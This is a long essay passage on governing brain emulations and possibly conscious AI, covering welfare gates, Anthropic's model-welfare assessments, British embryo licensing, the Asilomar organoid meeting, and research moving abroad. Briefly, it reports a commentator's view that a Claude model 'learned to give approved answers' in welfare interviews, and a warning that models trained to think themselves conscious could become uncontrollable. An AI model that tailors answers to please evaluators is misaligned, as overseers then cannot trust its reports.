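The second principle is stricter than the illustrative ladder. If a company wanted to build a mouse emulation that was likely to be conscious, solely to test drugs, the ladder would allow it with conditions. Butlin and Lappas would not allow it at the current stage, because the work would not help prevent AI suffering. The fourth principle would also be a change for a field that publishes its connectomes for anyone to download.

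Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's moratorium. They argue that research could identify conditions necessary for consciousness, which would let companies design useful systems that don't meet them. Since companies may create conscious AI by accident, halting consciousness research would not remove the danger and would leave regulators knowing less. This is a good argument against a ban on studying consciousness but a less convincing defence of building systems that might suffer, since the companies most eager to build them could use it too.

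The proposal is incomplete as a gate because it has no measurable trigger, the outside experts only advise, and an organisation that breaks its commitment faces no set penalty. Butlin and Lappas acknowledge that voluntary measures may fail against strong commercial incentives, and they think laws will probably be necessary.

### Welfare assessments before release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, seems to come closest to a welfare review in 2026. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists model welfare among the subjects investigated (Anthropic, 2026). The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a welfare section of nearly 40 pages, according to *Section 5*, a page in an online summary of the card. An outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, also interviewed the model. Another page of the summary, *Eleos AI Research*, reports that the model readily talked as if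 it had experiences but routinely added that it wasn't sure.

Such interviews are weak evidence. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded that a later model appeared to have "learned to give approved answers". In July, Claude Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that it had moral status, but its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after it had access to internal documents, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*. Decisions shouldn't rely heavily on a test result that changes this much with what the model has read.

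Some researchers study the models' internal activity instead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يتسبب التعامل مع الذكاء الاصطناعي ككيان واعٍ في تفاقم خطورته؟* describes an experiment by Cameron Berg, who founded a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, and a colleague. They found patterns of activity that matched positive and negative phrases, then switched these patterns on while models read about two arbitrary environments. The models tended to prefer the environment paired with the positive pattern, even when the two descriptions were identical. Berg said this showed that internal states affect the models' choices, not that the models feel anything. Seth was unsurprised, because models learn from human writing how people react to emotions.

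Anthropic's assessments have some features of a gate. A new model triggers them, and they produce a good deal of written evidence. But the company reviews its own product, Eleos doesn't appear to have any power to block a model's release, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have specified what findings would delay a release. No other large developer appears to publish anything comparable.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that work on model welfare is dangerous. He insists that AI systems are not conscious and warns that training them to believe they might be could make them impossible to control. His concern about training deserves attention, but developers could assess a model's welfare without telling the model that it may have rights. His certainty that no AI system can feel anything is harder to defend. Jeff Sebo, who directs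 a centre on minds and ethics at New York University, considers the probability of AI consciousness low but not zero, and thinks small precautions have few downsides (bdnews24, *Is AI conscious?*, 2026).

Anthropic adopted one such precaution in October 2026, when it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", according to Mowshowitz's *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*. The ban is in the company's terms of service, so it applies to customers and not to Anthropic's own training and testing.

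## Who could administer the gates

Anthropic assesses the welfare of its own models and decides what to do about the results. Gates for brain emulation would need an outsider to make that decision, and no existing body is an obvious choice. Embryo and stem cell research offer two working models. In Britain, a public regulator licenses embryo research by law. Stem cell scientists in many countries follow the ISSCR's guidelines, which universities, funders and journals have chosen to apply. Organoid researchers and ethicists have only begun to plan an international system of their own.

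### Six tests

These six questions for a would-be administrator come from analysis, not from any statute or published proposal:

1. Does it have the expertise to judge an emulation, including people who can find a pain pathway in a connectome?
2. Is it independent of the people whose work it reviews?
3. Can it inspect the software and the logs, or does it see only what a team submits?
4. Can it stop a project?
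5. Does it reach private companies and individuals as well as universities?
6. Can it update its rules as the science changes?

A body that does well on one test often does badly on another. The people who know most about emulation usually build emulations, so experts are seldom independent. The power to enter a private laboratory normally has to come from a statute, and statutes are slow to change.

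### How Britain licenses embryo research

Anyone doing research on human embryos in Britain needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also regulates fertility clinics. According to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, a team first gets approval from an independent research ethics committee and appoints a "person responsible", who must make sure that everyone in the laboratory obeys the law. The team then applies and pays a fee of £500 to £750.

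Peer reviewers check that the project meets the legal requirements, which include serving one of eight aims, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. They also check whether the project needs human embryos, and whether it needs the number and type requested. If they are satisfied, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through its protocols. A Licence Committee, which considers applications every other month, then decides whether to grant the licence. Most applications take up to four months, and a licence lasts up to three years.

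The peer reviewers' questions would be easy to adapt to emulation. A reviewer could ask whether a team needs an emulation or could manage with a simulation, and how many copies the team has to run.

A well-known case shows how two reviewers can obstruct each other. Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied to add gene editing to her laboratory's existing licence. According to HFEA's *Licence committee minutes 14 January 2016* (2016), inspectors found one shortcoming, the lack of ethics approval for the new work. The ethics committee had initially advised the laboratory to wait for the licence before seeking that approval. The Licence Committee solved the problem by granting the licence on condition that no gene editing took place until the ethics committee had agreed, as HFEA announced. If an emulation project needed approval from both a university and a national panel,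 the rules should specify which reviews it first.

The regulator keeps checking centres after it licenses them. By law it must inspect each one at least every two years, and HFEA's *How we regulate* explains that some inspections are unannounced and that the reports are public. If the Licence Committee is worried by what inspectors find, it can add conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

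The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* lets inspectors enter licensed premises at any reasonable time, examine equipment, copy records, watch the work and take away anything they may need as evidence. They can also demand electronic records in a form they can read, which would be essential for inspecting emulation research. If they suspect a crime somewhere else, they can ask a magistrate for a warrant to enter by force with the police.

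Growing an embryo past the 14-day limit can bring up to ten years in prison. Working without a licence or knowingly putting false information in an application can bring up to two years.

The HFEA seems to need its strongest powers very rarely. In reply to a 2012 request for information, it reported that it had not sought or used a search warrant in the previous three years. This may mean that scientists obey the law, or that nobody was looking for those who don't. The first explanation is more likely for embryos, because researchers get most of them from fertility clinics that the HFEA inspects. An emulation laboratory needs only a file and a computer, so its regulator would be less likely to notice unlicensed work and might need warrants more often.

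Licensing a small field needn't cost much. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords in 2005 that regulating embryo research cost £70,000 a year for an average of 12 licences, or about £6,000 each.

### Independent of laboratories, tied to a definition

The health secretary appoints the HFEA's members, so they don't owe their positions to the scientists they regulate. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) define a lay member as someone who has never been a registered doctor, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or had a direct part in commissioning or funding research on them. All members must declare their interests at every meeting, and the HFEA publishes a register of them. The full Authority usually meets in public at least six times a year, though it can discuss legal and commercially sensitive matters in private first. These arrangements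 protect the HFEA from laboratories' influence better than from the government's, because a minister who wanted faster research could appoint members who agreed.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority does less well at keeping up with science. It can revise its own code of practice and directions, but it can't extend its remit, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". That leaves out embryo models as well as emulations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of British regulation failing to keep pace with organoids, embryo models and laboratory-made eggs and sperm.

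Parliament would therefore have to pass a new law before anyone in Britain could license emulations. It could write the duty to review into the statute and leave the thresholds to the regulator. The regulator could then change a threshold, such as a neuron count, in months, while the powers of entry and the penalties stayed the same.

### How guidelines gain their force

The ISSCR has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Its guidelines work because other organisations apply them, as described in *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of a 2025 Asilomar conference on organoids. University stem cell committees use the guidelines when they review projects. Funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check that submitted papers do. A university scientist who ignored the guidelines could therefore lose permission to do the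 work, funding for it and the chance to publish it.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often scientists comply. A rate for organoid research would be hard to calculate because, as a working group at the meeting pointed out, there is no central record of how much research is going on. The best evidence is still the New York team's decision to keep to the 14-day limit even though no federal law required it. But that limit is unusually clear, and breaking it would have made the news, so the case is poor evidence that scientists follow less visible guidelines, such as the guideline on reporting certain projects to a committee.

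The three kinds of enforcement also happen at different times. A committee or funder can act before an experiment starts, while a journal reviews the work only after it is finished. Rejecting a paper may deter the next team, but it would come too late to protect an emulation that had already suffered.

### The other candidates

University committees, funders, owners of brain-scan data and computing companies could also run a gate or help to run one. The ratings in the table are judgements of how well licensing and the ISSCR's guidelines work in their own fields, and of how well the other four would probably work for emulation.

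| Administrator | Expertise | Independence | Inspection | Stopping work | Private projects | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory regulator, such as the HFEA | Good, with outside reviewers | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guidance quickly, scope slowly |
| ISSCR guidelines | Good | Partial | No | Only through others | Only if they want grants or papers | Every few years |
| University committee | Weak on software | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Quickly |
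| Funder | Can hire it | Partial | If the grant allows | By withdrawing money | No | With each new grant |
| Holder of brain data | Good | Poor | If the contract allows | Before releasing the data | Yes, if they need the data | Quickly, but not for released data |
| Computing provider | Poor | Poor | Sees usage, not purpose | Yes, on its own machines | Yes | Quickly |

A university committee can visit the laboratory at short notice, but it shares an employer with the researchers and may review only one emulation project in ten years. Funders could start soonest, because they can make review a condition of their next grants without waiting for a law. But they also want their projects to succeed, which is a reason to include outsiders on the review panel.

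Holders of brain data could enforce the gates for a while. Mapping a whole mouse brain will be so expensive that only one or two maps may exist for some years, and their owners could refuse to share them with teams that had not passed a review. They would lose this power once someone published a map, and they may also want to build the first emulation themselves. Computing providers have a similar conflict of interest because they would be refusing paying customers, and they could not block the many models small enough to run on a researcher's own machine.

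Using both as checkpoints would be safer. A supercomputer centre could ask for a licence number before allocating time to a large brain model, much as a pharmacist asks for a prescription. The centre's staff would only have to check that somebody qualified had judged whether the emulation could suffer.

Eon Systems' embodied fly is a useful test case for all six. The company's founder, Michael Andregg, announced it on X, and Eon's website reproduces the thread as *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he also wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, "but we take the possibility seriously". The fly very probably feels nothing, but if its makers take the possibility seriously, someone outside the company should be able to inspect it. A journal couldn't have insisted on this because the company announced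 the result online, and the owners of the wiring data couldn't have because the data were already public. A university committee would have had no authority over a startup, and a funder would have had none unless Eon wanted its money. Of the six, only a statutory regulator could have required an inspection.

### What the Asilomar meeting concluded

The organoid meeting took place from 10 to 12 November 2025 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The Dana Foundation and Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute funded it. Scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, journalists and editors attended on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to them by name. The report, published in September 2026, is by Brie Linkenhoker, whose company designed the conference.

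Participants thought existing oversight was insufficient for several reasons. University committees review one proposal at a time, so no committee assesses the combined work of hundreds of laboratories. The ISSCR has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and some participants doubted that sentience fell within its expertise. The National Academies write a report only when someone pays for one, and may never write another on organoids. This oversight is also mostly national, although the research is international.

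The history of human genome editing made participants wary of another series of one-off efforts. From 2015, several organisations studied embryo editing and produced overlapping but not fully consistent guidance. None had clear responsibility for following the subject, and one participant observed that few, if any, still follow it.

The Asilomar Conference report slightly overstates the current rules. It says the ISSCR requires scientists to report organoid work in a dish, but the guidelines exempt most such work even from reporting. The gap the participants identified is therefore larger than they suggested.

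Participants also proposed "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would move a project from simple reporting to mandatory ethical review. To find them, researchers would compare organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience. They would also watch for sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. The largest organoids already have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. However, an organoid in a dish has no senses, muscles or body to regulate.

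The report leaves the thresholds to academics, who would work in parallel with the people drafting the guidelines. The drafters would not normally wait for the academics to finish, so the first guidelines could appear without any trigger for mandatory review. Leaving the thresholds open is understandable for organoids, whose complexity is hard to measure, but drafters of rules for emulation could start with a provisional neuron count and correct it later.

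Seven working groups then discussed what a permanent system should do, and the report combines their answers into five functions:

- It would follow publications, conferences and funding to spot new capabilities early.
- It would hold regular meetings of scientists, ethicists, patients, editors and policymakers.
- It would write specific guidance on matters such as consent and the welfare of animals with transplants.
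- It would advise and train the committees that review individual projects.
- It would study public attitudes and help people discuss the research.

The groups also agreed on seven principles. The system should be international, with authority spread between regions, and include many kinds of people besides scientists. It should work in public, put little burden on researchers, respond quickly and have several sources of funding. The seventh principle was comfort with ambiguity, which in practice means admitting what nobody knows, revising the guidance regularly and not banning research because of speculation alone.

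No group found a complete model to copy. Participants admired how funders and journals reinforce the ISSCR's guidelines, and the Nuffield Council's work on public attitudes to mitochondrial DNA research. They learned from the International Brain Initiative that neuroscientists can coordinate across borders. Even the overlap between genome editing organisations was useful, because when one became inactive, others carried on. Participants also discussed ARRIGE, an association for responsible genome editing that brings together scientists and other interested people.

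The groups did not decide whether to create a new organisation or give the job to an existing one, such as the World Health Organization or the ISSCR. A new body could concentrate on organoids but would start with no reputation and perhaps no money. Existing bodies have other priorities, and the international ones face political constraints. The groups also did not specify who would choose the members, whom the members would answer to, how often they would meet, or what would happen when regions disagreed. The report recommends a process of two to three years to draft guidelines, begin monitoring and design the organisation.

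### Light touch and its cost

Most of the groups preferred guidance to binding rules. Some participants thought the new body should only advise, recommending regulation if guidance failed, because an advisory body would be more flexible and attract less political pressure. They hoped that journals, funders and societies would provide incentives to comply, but did not work out how.

On the six tests, this system would probably do well on expertise and updating. It would have no power to inspect or stop anything, and it would cover companies only if they chose to cooperate. The groups listed ways the system could fail, such as too much bureaucracy, too little money, weak support from scientists and unnecessary delay to ethical research, but they did not list letting a harmful experiment through. Those priorities may be reasonable while organoids almost certainly feel nothing, but they would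 be poor ones for overseeing an emulated mouse.

A group suggested that the new body could act as a consultation service for local committees at all times, not only in emergencies. This would suit emulation well, because a university is unlikely to keep an expert on emulated pain for a project that comes along once a decade. A shared panel could advise all universities and draw on the advice it gave in earlier cases.

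### A field of fewer than 500 people

Brain emulation has no society comparable to the ISSCR, and with fewer than 500 people worldwide, the field may be too small to support one. Its size also makes independent peer review difficult. On the project page for their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues credit 41 outside experts with reviewing and shaping it. Together with the five authors, that makes 46 people, or more than 9% of the field if all of them count as members. Many of the rest have presumably worked or competed with one of them, or applied to the same funders.

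A panel could deal with this by letting people who build emulations answer factual questions but allowing only people who don't build them to vote. The builders could be asked, for example, whether a model contains a working pain pathway or whether the experiment needs a thousand copies. The British definition of a lay member could be adapted to exclude anyone who has built emulations, funded them or owned shares in a company that builds them. Specialists in animal pain would still qualify, as would many computational neuroscientists and software auditors.

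The small size also helps, because a single meeting could include most of the teams. If licensing began at Gate 3 of the illustrative ladder, none of the seven models compared earlier would need a licence yet. A regulator created only for emulation would have nothing to do, so it would make more sense to add a small unit to an existing regulator. In Britain, that might be the Home Office, which regulates animal research. Its inspectors already know a good deal about pain, but they would have to learn to read code or hire someone who could.

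Until a legislature acts, a few funders could share a review panel and require their grantees to use it. The panel could build records and precedents that a regulator might later adopt.

### What Carboncopies offers

The Carboncopies Foundation, the charity behind Linssen and Koene's fidelity tests, comes closest to writing rules for the field. The summary in its *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation says people must settle questions such as who is responsible for an emulated mind's well-being before the technology matures. The framework is open to public comment, and the charity develops it with its own journal club on consciousness.

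The framework is useful mainly as a list of questions. Its summary mentions principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, but no trigger, reviewer or penalty. The first hard cases will almost certainly concern animals, yet the framework's themes fit emulated people better. For example, whether a copy is the same individual as the original matters a great deal to someone who hopes to be uploaded, but hardly at all to a mouse in pain.

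The Carboncopies Foundation, a charity, also invites anyone to report an ethical concern through a form on its *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* page. A member of its own ethics team reviews each report. The Human Brain Project had a similar form, but also had independent advisers who could take up an issue.

Carboncopies Foundation would have a conflict of interest if it ran the gates. Its *Transparency and Trust* states a vision of an "expedited future" with whole-brain emulation and a mission to "identify, facilitate, and conduct the research" that will deliver it. The charity asks for donations on that basis. Its largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, concerns how to build and validate working models from brain data. It also offers to assess startups and research claims for investors, according to its *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*. It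 could therefore be judging its own projects, its collaborators' projects and companies that its clients had invested in. This does not suggest bad faith, but a body that exists to bring emulation sooner will find it hard to tell a promising project to wait a year.

Advocates can nevertheless be strict about other people's claims. When Eon's video spread, the charity Carboncopies Foundation published *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which criticised "science by press release" and called for agreed definitions and success criteria. Hype could discredit the whole field, so the charity has an interest in challenging exaggerated results, which makes it a credible critic of them. That interest is much less help with welfare, where the temptation for advocates is to play down what an emulation might feel.

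The ISSCR has a milder version of the same conflict, since stem cell scientists help write the rules for stem cell science. The conflict is tolerable because universities, funders and journals can reject the guidelines or add to them. Carboncopies could reasonably write the technical standards for testing an emulation, provided an independent body decided whether to use them and when a project had to stop.

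### Who would speak for the emulation

The Asilomar participants wanted a wide range of people in their oversight system, including patient advocates, animal welfare experts, religious representatives, editors and funders. The animal welfare experts could speak for a rat with transplanted tissue, but nobody on the list has the job of speaking for an organoid. The patient advocates at the meeting, who represented families with conditions such as Rett syndrome and severe autism, made clear that they did not want research to slow down. They have every right to argue this, but if a panel for emulations heard only from patients and scientists, everyone it heard from might benefit from the research.

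The British embryo regulator doesn't appoint a representative for each embryo either. It has less need to, because the fixed limit ends every experiment long before an embryo could feel anything. An emulation of an adult mouse has no such period of safety, so it has a greater need for a representative.

A regulator could appoint an advocate for each large emulation and fund the role from licence fees, so that the research team couldn't choose or dismiss the advocate. The advocate would read the logs, ask why a painful run was necessary and propose a gentler version. If something looked wrong, the advocate could order a short pause, perhaps two weeks, while the panel decided. A power to pause is safer than a veto because an advocate whose whole job is to object may object to everything.

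The advocate for an emulated mouse would have to work from its circuits and behaviour, as a vet does. An emulated person might be able to speak but would still need an advocate, because the people running the program could edit its memories, reward it for agreeing, or restore an earlier copy each time it complained, and then present the last, contented version to the panel. The advocate would need to see the discarded versions too. For an emulation of a particular person, the donor could name an advocate before the scan, as people now choose a relative to make medical decisions for them. The donor should also say what the advocate must do if the emulation disagrees with the donor's instructions, since it may come to want something the donor never expected.

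## Moving research to permissive jurisdictions

A regulator's inspectors have no authority in another country, and neither does any advocate it appoints for an emulation. If Britain required a full review of large mouse emulations and a neighbouring country required none, a British team could run its model there. Other teams might follow. Scientists and companies would complain that Britain was losing jobs and discoveries because of the rules, and ministers might relax them. If this happened everywhere, the country with the weakest rules would in effect set the standard for the rest.

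Stem cell research is the best-studied test of whether restrictions push research to permissive jurisdictions. American restrictions slowed the work, but money and collaborations moved more than researchers did. Some countries with demanding licensing systems did unusually well.

### The American limits of 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them normally destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. According to Kheriaty, 78 lines eventually qualified, but only 21 proved usable. Scientists with other funding could still create new lines unless their state forbade it.

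Politicians feared that scientists would leave. Their main example was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. But *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) notes that Pedersen decided to go before Bush announced limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and blamed political uncertainty for his move.

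In late 2005 Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and received 365 usable replies. He also received 1,029 usable replies from a comparison group of biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the comparison group. Working in a state with restrictive laws raised a stem cell scientist's rated likelihood of leaving by about one point on a ten-point scale, after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and conditions that affected every biomedical scientist in the state.

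Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times more likely than their counterparts to have received a job offer in the previous year, according to another article by Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). They were also 5.3 times more likely to have received an offer from abroad.

These differences are large, but they reflect offers and intentions rather than actual moves. About two-thirds of the stem cell scientists didn't reply, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to answer. Collaborators also mattered more than policy. When Levine asked what would matter most in a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of their collaborators and 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. The addresses on scientists' published papers show no clear exodus either. Moves abroad rose briefly around 2003, but the rise was small enough to be due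 to chance.

Countries' shares of published research changed more than researchers' locations did. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 that reported using or creating human embryonic stem cells. American output fell behind that of other countries after 2002. Yet 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004 were American, so new American teams were still entering the field.

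Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American stem cell research. They counted later papers that cited the field's early discoveries and compared the trend with citations to early papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that became available at about the same time and to which the policy did not apply. American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered from 2004 to 2007.

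Researchers at elite universities who found other funding drove the recovery, along with some Americans who worked with partners in less restrictive countries. Working with foreign partners is a kind of relocation, although nobody has to emigrate. An emulation team could do the same by designing a model at home and asking a foreign partner to run it.

### Strict rules that didn't drive research away

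Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, calculated each country's share of the research papers published up to 2006 that cited the first report of human embryonic stem cells. He did the same for RNA interference and, for comparison, for 50 randomly chosen, highly cited papers in molecular biology and genetics. American scientists produced 36% of the stem cell papers, 47% of the RNA interference papers and 46% of the comparison group. Singapore's share of the stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of the comparison group, and the ratio for Israel was 6.5.

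Britain also did better in stem cells than in biology generally, although it licensed embryo research strictly. Australia did too, despite banning cloning to make stem cells until December 2006. The countries that fell behind had varied rules, but typically their political disputes were long and their scientists didn't know what the law would soon allow.

This is the best evidence that strict but clear licensing can attract research, but it is only suggestive. Britain, Israel and Singapore also gave the field public money, so Levine's comparison can't separate the effect of clear rules from that of funding. The British system imposed demanding procedures but permitted most of what scientists wanted to do, so it doesn't show that researchers would welcome an equally clear rule forbidding their experiments. For emulation, the evidence favours a reviewer who usually approves projects, with conditions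 and by a known date, over a pause of unknown length.

### Monkey embryos, edited babies and stem cell clinics

In July 2019 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that an international team had created embryos containing both human and monkey cells. Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte of the Salk Institute in California led the project, but the team worked in China "to avoid legal issues", according to *El País* as cited in The Scientist's *First Human-Monkey Chimeras Developed in China*. The main American obstacle was again funding. Genetic Literacy Project's *Human-monkey chimeras created in China in quest to grow transplantable human organs* (2019) states that NIH forbids using federal funds to create such embryos.

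The team also had a scientific reason to work in China. The Salk Institute (2021) credits a later human–monkey experiment to a technique for keeping monkey embryos alive outside the body, which Weizhi Ji's group in Kunming developed. In a Salk Institute (2019) statement, Ji attributed his group's success to long experience with primates and an established IVF programme. The institute has an interest in giving scientific reasons for going abroad, but these are credible because few laboratories could have done the work. Both motives probably mattered, and a change in American funding rules alone might not have brought the project to the United States.

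He Jiankui's case is often cited as an example of research escaping to a permissive country, but he exploited weak checks rather than permissive law. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had trained in the United States but returned to China in 2012 for a university post in Shenzhen, years before the experiment. Chinese guidelines already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A court found that his team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. The scandal led China to make such experiments a specific crime.

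Patients do much of the travelling to clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments. Some clinics have set up in countries with light regulation, and avoiding rules is plainly part of their business. But hundreds have opened in the United States, where many claimed that injecting patients with their own processed cells was ordinary medical practice and not the manufacture of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration had to go to court to establish otherwise. A company has no need to move if it can argue that its product falls outside a definition, and a company that runs emulations could make a similar argument. The clinics also get their income from patients' fees, so they don't need research grants or journal papers.

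### Did strict countries relax their rules?

A common argument for looser rules is that strict ones could drive scientists away. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* calls this one of the "most persuasive weapons" of supporters of embryonic stem cell research. The Scientist's *NIH stem cell chief resigns* quotes the law professor John Robertson as saying, when the head of NIH's stem cell work resigned, that federal policy was "shifting the comparative advantage elsewhere".

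Several American states responded by funding the research themselves. In November 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years, and by October 2006 four more states had promised funds. In the same surveys, Levine found that a third of the job offers to stem cell scientists were for posts in California, compared with 11% of the offers to other researchers. Congress twice voted to relax the federal limits, but President Bush vetoed both bills, and the limits remained until President Obama lifted them in March 2009.

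Competition was only one of the reasons for that change, since patients' groups had campaigned for it in the hope of cures. The change didn't settle the matter either. Kheriaty reports that in 2026 NIH asked the public whether it should keep funding research that depends on destroying embryos. Other strict rules have lasted despite more permissive ones nearby. The Dutch ban on creating embryos for research survived for about 24 years although Britain allowed the practice. Governments can resist pressure to relax a rule for a long time when many voters support it, but rules protecting emulated mice may not have that much support.

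### Why an emulation can move more easily

A team that moves embryo research abroad needs a laboratory, trained staff and a supply of embryos, while a team can move an emulation by copying a file. The 2025 model of the mouse cortex has 26 billion synapses. At 12 bytes per synapse, enough to identify the two neurons and record the connection's strength, the wiring would take up about 312 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The microscope images used to map a real connectome are much larger, but nobody needs them to run the finished model.

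Emulation researchers can move their work abroad without travelling, by renting computers in another country and controlling them from their desks. A law that applied only to computers inside Britain would not cover a British team using a data centre in Singapore. A better law would cover anyone in Britain who directs an emulation, wherever the computer is, though it would still not cover a foreign partner who took over running it.

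Governments can no longer control the brain data for small animals. The fruit fly's wiring diagram is public, and no government could recall every copy. A strict rule on fly emulations in one country would therefore mostly hinder the laboratories that followed it.

### What stays in one place

Larger brains are different because somebody first has to scan them. A facility that can scan a whole mouse brain will need skilled staff who are hard to replace, and it could attract research as the primate laboratory in Kunming did. A strict country with such a facility would probably keep more projects than a permissive country without one. Human brain tissue is also hard to obtain without a hospital or tissue bank, which has to answer to local authorities. Regulators have much less control over mouse tissue, because any competent laboratory can breed mice.

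Very detailed brain models still need a supercomputer, and public institutions own many of the largest, which gives them some control over who uses them. That control will shrink as computers improve. Funders and journals have offices and reputations in particular countries, and scientists who move abroad often still want to be funded or published by them.

Stem cell research shows how much control one supplier can have. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 67% of the papers they examined used cell lines from a single institute in Wisconsin, and 52% used only those lines. Researchers had to sign an agreement to get the cells, so the institute could in principle have imposed ethical conditions on most of the field. But the papers also used 44 new lines that didn't qualify for American federal funding. The owners of the first mouse brain map would have similar control until others made their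 own maps or someone leaked the file.

### Tissue, data, grants and journals

British tissue banks already face a version of this problem. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics heard concerns that they might receive requests from countries where animal welfare standards are unknown or lower than Britain's, for example from researchers who want human tissue for transplanting organoids into animals. The banks may feel that they can't justify refusing. The third of the council's nine recommendations, made in May 2026, is that they refuse any overseas project whose intended use of the tissue would be illegal in Britain or would not comply with "accepted UK ethical standards".

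This would help a bank that wanted to refuse, but it relies on what applicants say they will do. The council accepts that a bank has limited knowledge of how people will later use its tissue. The legal half of the test would have no effect on emulation today, because British law doesn't forbid any emulation. The ethical half could apply only if a British body first set a standard. A brain bank could also require by contract that any scan of the tissue, and any model built from the scan, get the same approval it would need in Britain.

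Scanning facilities could put similar terms on their data. They might let anyone download an insect's connectome but require users of a mouse connectome to pass a review and not share the file. These terms would be hard to enforce, because a facility might never learn that a team in another country had broken them, and suing there would be slow. It would be safer for the facility to keep the mouse file and let approved teams run their models on its own computers, where staff could log every run. But outside scientists would then find it harder to check published results, and neuroscientists have gained a great deal from sharing data freely. These drawbacks are acceptable for a mammal's whole brain but not for a fly's.

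Funders could bar grant holders from directing a large emulation without review, in any country and with anyone's money. The American stem cell policy of 2001 restricted only federal funding, so scientists could do unapproved work with other money. A similar rule for emulation would let a professor run a reviewed model with a public grant and an unreviewed one with a donor's money. The condition should also cover foreign partners who use the team's models, since collaboration was one of the ways Americans avoided the stem cell limits. Universities would object that a funder shouldn't control work it doesn't pay for. This objection has some merit, so the condition should apply only to the few projects that would need full review at home.

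Journals could ask where a team ran its emulation and who reviewed it, then apply one standard to every country. That would remove much of an academic's reason to go abroad. It would work less well on people who want fame more than academic credit. He Jiankui, for example, announced the birth of gene-edited babies in online videos, without a published paper. Journals would also need to agree on the standard, or authors would submit to a less strict journal. International guidance of the kind organoid researchers discussed at Asilomar would make agreement easier.

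### A private firm that doesn't publish

These measures work best on university scientists. The ratings below are judgements of how well each measure would work on two kinds of team that have gone abroad.

| Measure | University team | Private firm that doesn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue bank refuses | Works if the team needs the bank's tissue | The same, but the firm may hide its purpose |
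| Terms on downloaded data | Fairly good, since the team will want more data later | Weak, because a breach is hard to detect |
| Data stay on the facility's computers | Good until another map exists | Good until another map exists |
| Supercomputer centre asks for proof of review | Good for the most detailed models | Good unless the firm buys its own machines |
| Funder's conditions | Good | None |
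| Journal refuses the paper | Good as a deterrent, but late | None |

The firm doesn't want the rewards that funders and journals offer. The measures that still work on it all withhold something it needs before it can run the model. A government that wants to control private emulation should therefore focus on the scanning facilities, starting before the first map of a whole mouse brain is finished.

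Staged review could also reach firms abroad through their customers. If a company in a country without rules sold drug tests on emulated mice, a drug regulator elsewhere could refuse the results unless an approved reviewer had cleared the emulation, wherever it ran. No regulator is known to have proposed this. Such a rule would affect even companies that never apply for a grant or publish a paper, because pharmaceutical firms wouldn't pay for tests they couldn't use. It would not stop a firm that used emulations only to design its own products, such as software for robots.

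The remaining way to control such a firm is a law that applies to a country's citizens and companies wherever they act, as some bribery laws do. Prosecutors would need evidence from inside the firm, most likely from an employee, and they could do nothing about a foreign company with foreign staff. But a firm that avoided every other control would have to scan its own mouse brain, buy its own computers and find investors willing to pay for both. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would cost a billion dollars or more, so few firms could do this for now.
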